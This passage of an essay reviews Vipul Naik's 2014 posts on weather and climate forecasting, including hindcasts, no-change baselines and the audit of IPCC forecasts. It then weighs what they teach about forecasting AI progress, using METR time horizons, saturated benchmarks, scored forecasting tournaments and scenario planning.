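| A few years to a few decades | Slow ocean cycles, solar activity and volcanic eruptions |
| A century | Greenhouse gases, and so human decisions about emissions |

Naik's list skips the range from two to six weeks, where the atmosphere's starting state has little remaining effect and the ocean's influence is still weak. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that an experimental version of the machine-learning model AIFS now matches ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week two to week six, with smaller systematic errors.

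Naik uses three categories of uncertainty from Silver, who credits them to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt. Initial-condition uncertainty comes from not knowing the present state exactly. It dominates weather forecasts and fades over several years. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how outside influences such as emissions will change, and it grows with time. Structural uncertainty comes from faults in the model and is about equally troublesome at every forecast range.

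Weather forecasters made most of their progress by improving their models and by using better observations and data assimilation to reduce errors in the estimated starting state of the atmosphere. Better observations of today's atmosphere would barely improve a forecast for 2100. The US government explainer *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years* says that a climate model is meant to predict Chicago's average August high over the 2030s, not its high on 15 August 2035. That average depends on *boundary conditions*, such as the composition of the air and the layout of land and ocean, which limit what weather is possible.

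Failure to forecast the weather three weeks ahead is no evidence against a climate projection. Accurate five-day forecasts are only weak evidence for one. Weather and climate models share physical equations, so success with weather suggests that the modellers have some of the structure right. But the slow processes that matter over a century barely affect a five-day forecast, so daily scores hardly test them.

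### Naik's temperature trends

In *Time series forecasting for global temperature*, Naik started with the temperature record alone, using data going back to 1850. He subtracted the first temperature from the last and got a rise of about 0.54°C per century. A regression line, which uses every year's reading, gave about 0.4°C. The first figure is higher because it depends only on the first and last readings, and temperatures had risen well above the long-run trend since the 1970s.

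A straight line would make physical sense under one condition. Warming is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, C. If C grows exponentially from a starting value C₀ at a rate g, then after t years:

warming = k × ln(C/C₀) = k × g × t

Here k is a constant, so the warming is the same every year. But Naik saw that carbon dioxide had not grown steadily. It rose by only 15 parts per million between 1900 and 1940, then by about 1 part per million a year from 1960 to 1990 and about 2 a year from 1990 to 2010. This is a serious problem for both trend lines, because they average a long period of slow growth with a short period of fast growth and project that average forward.

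Naik noticed this too, but he was more struck that temperatures had not kept up with carbon dioxide. He described them as flat from 1945 to 1978, rising fast until 1998, and nearly flat since. He thought this counted against the theory that carbon dioxide drives the long-term trend, though he allowed that large natural swings could be masking a large human effect.

Commenters objected that 1998 was an exceptionally hot El Niño year, so measuring from it would understate later warming. Naik replied that this could not explain about 15 years of slow warming. One commenter suggested that the missing heat had gone into the sea, which Naik later called one of the more promising explanations. Another criticised models that explain temperature by ocean cycles. Nobody can reliably forecast those cycles, and the indices that track them partly measure the warming they are supposed to explain.

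### The no-change forecast

Naik also wrote that climate models had not consistently beaten simple rules, and cited a draft by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013) argue the same in an unpublished manuscript, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*. They compare a forecast of no change in temperature against a forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade, the rate that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave in its 1990 and 1992 reports for a future without new limits on emissions.

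In earlier tests by Green and colleagues, forecasts using the IPCC's warming rate had errors 45% larger than the no-change forecast at one to ten years ahead, and nearly 13 times larger at 99 to 100 years. The second figure means very little. The temperature record begins in 1850, and any hundred-year test published in 2009 had to start before about 1910, so the test applied a rate meant for rapidly rising emissions to a period when carbon dioxide was rising slowly. The IPCC never made such a forecast, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

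Their other evidence is better. Forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes tried six inexpensive ways of extending the temperature series, and all six beat the IPCC rate over the 20 years to 2007. Green and colleagues then found that the no-change forecast did about as well as the average of the six methods.

J. Scott Armstrong also challenged former US vice president Al Gore to bet on whether temperatures from 2008 to 2017 would be closer to the 2007 average or to the IPCC's projected rate of warming. By December 2012, the no-change forecast had been closer in 40 of 60 months, and its total error was 14% smaller. But the two forecasts were only 0.15°C apart after five years, and Green and colleagues say that random variation could easily determine the result over such a short period.

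### What happened after 2014

The years since Naik's post can be used to test the rules, because nobody could have fitted the rules to data from those years in advance. The table extends each rule by 11 years, from 2014 to 2025.

| Rule | Warming expected, 2014–2025 (°C) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| Naik's regression line (0.4°C per century) | 0.04 |
| Naik's end-to-end trend (0.54°C per century) | 0.06 |
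| IPCC rate from 1990 (0.3°C per decade) | 0.33 |

The slowdown in warming after 1998 did not last. The main global temperature records show 2025 as roughly 0.4°C warmer than 2014. The IPCC rate came by far the closest to this rise, while both of Naik's lines were barely better than a forecast of no change. Comparing two single years is crude, since El Niño can shift a year's average by 0.1 or 0.2°C. But even if 0.2°C of the rise were temporary, the rest would be more than three times the rise that either line implied.

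The IPCC rate looks less accurate over the full period from 1990 to 2025. It implies 1.05°C of warming, about half more than the actual figure of roughly 0.7°C, so its skill against a no-change forecast is about 1 − 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Naik's steeper line would have given only 0.19°C over the same period. By Naik's standard, the IPCC projection did have forecasting value. It also depended on an assumption about emissions, so some of the error may come from the emissions scenario rather than the physics.

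### Why hindcasts are weaker tests

Few people can wait 35 years to check a forecast, so climate modellers rely on hindcasts, in which a model predicts a past period without using that period's data. Naik points out that it is hard to keep the data from influencing the model. Even if the model never receives the temperatures for 1985 to 1995, its builders know them, and that knowledge can influence which processes they include and which settings they keep. A commenter added that modellers may drop simulations that fail to match history without reporting them, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts a good match took.

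Simple rules have the same weakness. Naik's post shows a forecast by the geophysicist Syun Akasofu that combines a straight line with a wave and fits the slow warming after 2000, but Akasofu's paper appeared in 2013, when the slowdown was already visible. Fildes and Kourentzes also knew the temperatures they tested their methods on.

GraphCast's win over HRES was also in a hindcast, but a few months of daily forecasts were enough to check whether machine-learned models really had that advantage. Longer-range forecasts take longer to check. The events that make weather predictable a month ahead happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for its six-week model and tested the model on those five years. Climate forecasts leave very little data to hold back, because the record Naik used, from 1850 to 2014, contains eight separate 20-year periods and only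 one complete century.

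## What the weather case can and cannot teach about forecasting AI

Climate modellers can test a hundred-year forecast against one complete century of temperatures, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have no earlier arrival to test against. Naik directly addressed the problem of forecasting AI in only two posts, both near the end of the series. One was on scenario planning, and the other, dated 30 July 2014, gave his concluding tips.

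Six of Naik's twelve tips include a short judgement on AI forecasting. His "rough impression" was that AI forecasters learned little from other fields and relied on Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) and the idea that technology behaves differently from the physical world. He wanted at least some of them to study forecasting in other fields and explain which lessons carried over. He also advised people to record their forecasts and reasoning at the time, because nobody can later reconstruct what they would have predicted without hindsight. He recommended collecting data early, but saw little urgency for AI because computing hardware and software already had decent records. He thought the field was too young for elaborate statistics and recommended simple models with comments from experts.

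Naik names no insular AI forecast. He had studied insularity in climate science.

### The audit of the climate forecasts

In *The insularity critique of climate science*, Naik collects complaints that climate scientists ignored research on forecasting, misused statistics, wrote poor software and were slow to share data and code. He thought many of these complaints were broadly right, but added that most academic fields are insular. One possible cause, he suggested, is that a small, obscure field has little reason to set up good practices, and by the time the field matters, people are used to the bad ones. If so, AI forecasting in 2014 was at the stage when good practices were easiest to set up.

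The first complaint is based on an audit by two forecasting researchers, Green and Armstrong (2007). For *Global Warming*, they asked 240 experts, most of them IPCC authors or reviewers, for the most credible long-range temperature forecasts. Only 51 gave useful answers, and 30 of those pointed to the IPCC's report. Green and Armstrong then rated the report's chapter on climate models against a list of 140 forecasting principles. They judged 127 relevant, had enough information to rate 89, and concluded that the chapter violated 72, 60 of them clearly.

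The two raters each spent about an hour on the ratings. Both had helped develop the rating software, and nobody accepted their invitation to do an independent audit. They rated chapter 8, which evaluates the models, although the forecasts are in chapter 10.

Some of the 72 principles bear directly on accuracy, such as comparing the track records of different methods. Others are about dealing with clients, such as agreeing beforehand what to do in response to each possible forecast. Weather forecasters would break a few of the principles too, such as keeping methods simple and not comparing them by root-mean-square error, which Lynch used to score the ENIAC forecasts. Yet Green and Armstrong accept that experts can forecast weather up to five days ahead because they get good feedback, so a forecaster can evidently break several of the principles and still do well.

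The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt replied in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) with a mock audit of their audit. He wrote that Green and Armstrong had read one chapter, spoken to none of the roughly 20 climate modelling groups and misunderstood how modellers test their work. Modellers tune their models mainly to the present climate, so simulating ancient climates is a real test. Modellers had also forecast the effects of the Pinatubo volcanic eruption. In the comments, Schmidt called the forecasting principles mostly common sense and offered to show why the rating was wrong for any ten that the IPCC had supposedly broken.

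Naik thought this reply careless. He considered it false that the auditors had talked to nobody, since they had written to 240 experts. But Schmidt's charge was narrower than that, and asking experts for references is not the same as talking with them. Naik also discounted tests against a past that the modellers already knew. That objection is fair for the ancient climates, but it doesn't apply to the Pinatubo forecast.

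Commenters on Naik's post criticized the audit more harshly. One thought the principles were mostly sensible but found their application comic. Another, drnickbone, objected that the auditors had not examined the 700 or so papers behind the chapter, and that a low score for procedure was a strange reason to prefer a forecast of no change. Naik conceded that the audit may have been sloppy. He said he was more interested in whether climate scientists had considered the principles at all than in whether their conclusions were right.

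He has a point on that narrower question. But the audit is mainly evidence of unfamiliar practice and patchy documentation, and only very weak evidence of bad forecasts. Green and Armstrong claimed much more, writing that predictions of warming had no more credence than predictions of cooling. The warming rate that the IPCC projected in 1990 ran too high, but it has since proved more accurate than the no-change forecast. Similarly, Naik's impression that AI forecasters were insular was a reason to check their forecasts, but it didn't show that the forecasts were bad.

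### Scenarios instead of dates

Naik's larger proposal was to put less effort into predicting dates. In *Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting* (2014), he describes scenario analysis as working out several futures in detail, separating what they share from what varies, and identifying early signs of each. Planners then look for strategies that work in all of them.

Naik preferred scenario planning for AI because uncertainty about software comes on top of uncertainty about hardware, and even Moore's law seemed near its end after about 50 steady years. He also thought that asking experts for dates produced a false sense of precision, while asking for detailed scenarios might make them think. Planners in climate and energy already used scenarios.

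Nobody can wait a century to see which scenario comes true, so Naik suggested building scenarios in steps of 10 to 15 years, with new scenarios branching from each earlier one. Three new scenarios from each earlier one would give 27 after three steps, unless some merged.

A commenter, jbash, asked why anyone had to choose between forecasts and scenarios, and found Naik's case against forecasts with specific dates more convincing than his case for scenarios. Both points seem right. A planner with 27 scenarios still has to decide which ones to spend money preparing for, and that takes at least rough probabilities. Naik himself had written, in discussing the IPCC, that scenarios often contain implicit forecasts.

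Another commenter, Lalartu, wanted to ask when computers will be better AI developers than people, a more specific question than when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters have since asked similar questions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) accompanies a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress and estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". One of its methods extends a measured trend. The project combines a scenario with a dated forecast, as jbash had suggested.

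### No equations, and benchmarks that wear out

Meteorologists had nearly all their equations before they had the data or the computers. AI forecasters have no established law for calculating next year's AI abilities from this year's abilities and the computing power used in between. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), breaks the problem into parts, but its original version used a measured trend in AI performance to estimate how much computing power an automated programmer would need.

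Machine-learned weather models make forecasts without using physical equations, but they were trained on about 40 years of global data, during which the laws governing the atmosphere stayed the same. People forecasting AI have a few years of test scores from systems whose designs keep changing.

The best-known scores come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. METR switched to a new set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time of the time horizon stayed at 196 days. This is reassuring, although the three oldest models in the new trend kept their scores from the old tasks.

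By the time of METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the best models could solve nearly all of the new tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on the model's ability, and nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real.

Scores also rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

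A mathematics test becomes less useful for tracking progress once models solve nearly everything in it, because a much better model can score only a little higher. A thermometer would have the same defect if its scale stopped at 30°C, since it would give the same reading at 31°C and 45°C. Epoch can write a harder test, but 20% on the new test can't be compared directly with 97% on the old one, whereas 20°C means the same now as it did in 1950. Time horizons avoid part of the problem because hours have no maximum, but METR still has to find tasks long enough to challenge the latest models, and people to time on them.

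METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was becoming more difficult. Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. It showed that forecasters know the growth rate much better than the level of the horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of three hours could then be anything from 1.3 to 7 hours.

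It is also unclear how much we can infer about ordinary work from a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's measure with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of METR's newer tests give similar reason for doubt. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

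### Forecasts of AI that people have scored

AI forecasters now get some feedback too, which was rare when Naik wrote. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to be resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

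| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to something that happens does not prove that a forecast was bad, but all four errors here went in the same direction. The forecasters were not simply cautious about technology, since the superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

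More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). If the experts had thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast would have implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

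The same panel forecast METR's measure in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

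Feedback this quick should help people improve their short-range forecasts. It helps much less with the long-range question that interested MIRI. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions barely correlated with their views about risks by 2100, so the scores could not show whose long-range views to trust. Daily weather scores likewise cannot show whose views about the climate in 2100 to trust.

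### Baselines and pooled forecasts

AI forecasters do have a baseline. The obvious one is that the recent trend will continue:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either this kind of extrapolation or a forecast of no change. This supports Naik's advice to start with simple models. But the result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. A no-change forecast probably did much worse on the AI questions.

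A trend also depends on how far back the forecaster starts it. *METR Time Horizons* compares a doubling time of 7 months, the original estimate, with one of 3.5 months for more recent models. From a time horizon of one hour, the first gives about 11 hours after two years and the second about 116. A forecaster who wants to claim skill against the trend therefore has to specify beforehand which trend they are using.

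In AI forecasting, the nearest thing to an ensemble is a pool of forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the trend.

The spread of a weather ensemble has a firmer basis than the spread of a panel's forecasts. It comes largely from measurement error, and forecasters can check whether it rains on about 80% of the days when they give an 80% chance. A panel's spread reflects differences of opinion, and its members may share the same mistake, as they apparently did about AI benchmarks.

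People can easily misread a pooled forecast, such as the panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together these figures imply only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, but a reader could mistake 2050 for the date when AGI becomes more likely than not.

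### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for learning from meteorologists is that some of their habits are useful even without their equations. Someone who wrote down dated forecasts in 2022, compared them with the trend and combined them with other people's would probably have beaten most individuals in the tournament. The institute's work also partly addresses Naik's complaint of insularity, because it applies general forecasting research to AI.

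The lack of equations is a serious objection to taking the analogy further. Another is that human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so if somebody predicts the right year, nobody will be able to repeat the test to find out whether the method was good or the forecaster was lucky.

Forecasts of AI, unlike forecasts of storms, can also change what they predict. A widely believed prediction that powerful AI is close may attract investment that speeds up its development, or lead governments to slow it down. Naik listed the influence of forecasts on real decisions among his tips, but did not have time to look into it.

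AI can also speed up its own development. Newsroom America reports METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If this continues, trends from earlier years could be a poor guide to future progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Naik had recommended open data and open debate to protect against groupthink.

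In these respects AI timelines are closer to climate forecasts than to weather forecasts. drnickbone remarked that even a perfect climate model in 1900 would have got the twentieth century wrong, because nobody could have predicted the emissions. Climate scientists deal with this by using scenarios for what people will do and physics for how the climate will respond. AI forecasters can use scenarios too, which is probably the best argument for Naik's proposal, but they have nothing as well tested as physics to combine with them.

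### Muehlhauser's review and the later use of the posts

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Naik's work, was at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asked how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they had little incentive to be accurate when nobody planned to check. In most cases he also had no baseline for comparison, so he could not tell a difficult forecast from an easy one.

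Muehlhauser's *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* supports Naik's advice on recording forecasts but weakens the analogy with weather. It points out that forecasters in data-rich fields such as weather and sports may score well simply because their subjects are easier to predict. Muehlhauser did not conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible, and his organisation went on making such forecasts to learn from them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to treating feasibility as a yes-or-no question, since some long-range forecasts are trivially easy and others hopeless. That seems right, and it applies to AI too, where forecasts of next year's time horizon and of the arrival of AGI have very different chances of being accurate.

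There is little sign that anyone else built on Naik's posts. The only later LessWrong posts listed as linking to the scenario post and the insularity post are his own. These lists omit private influence and citations elsewhere, so they can't rule out other uses. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Long-range forecasting* recommends four works for further reading, including Muehlhauser's review but nothing by Naik.
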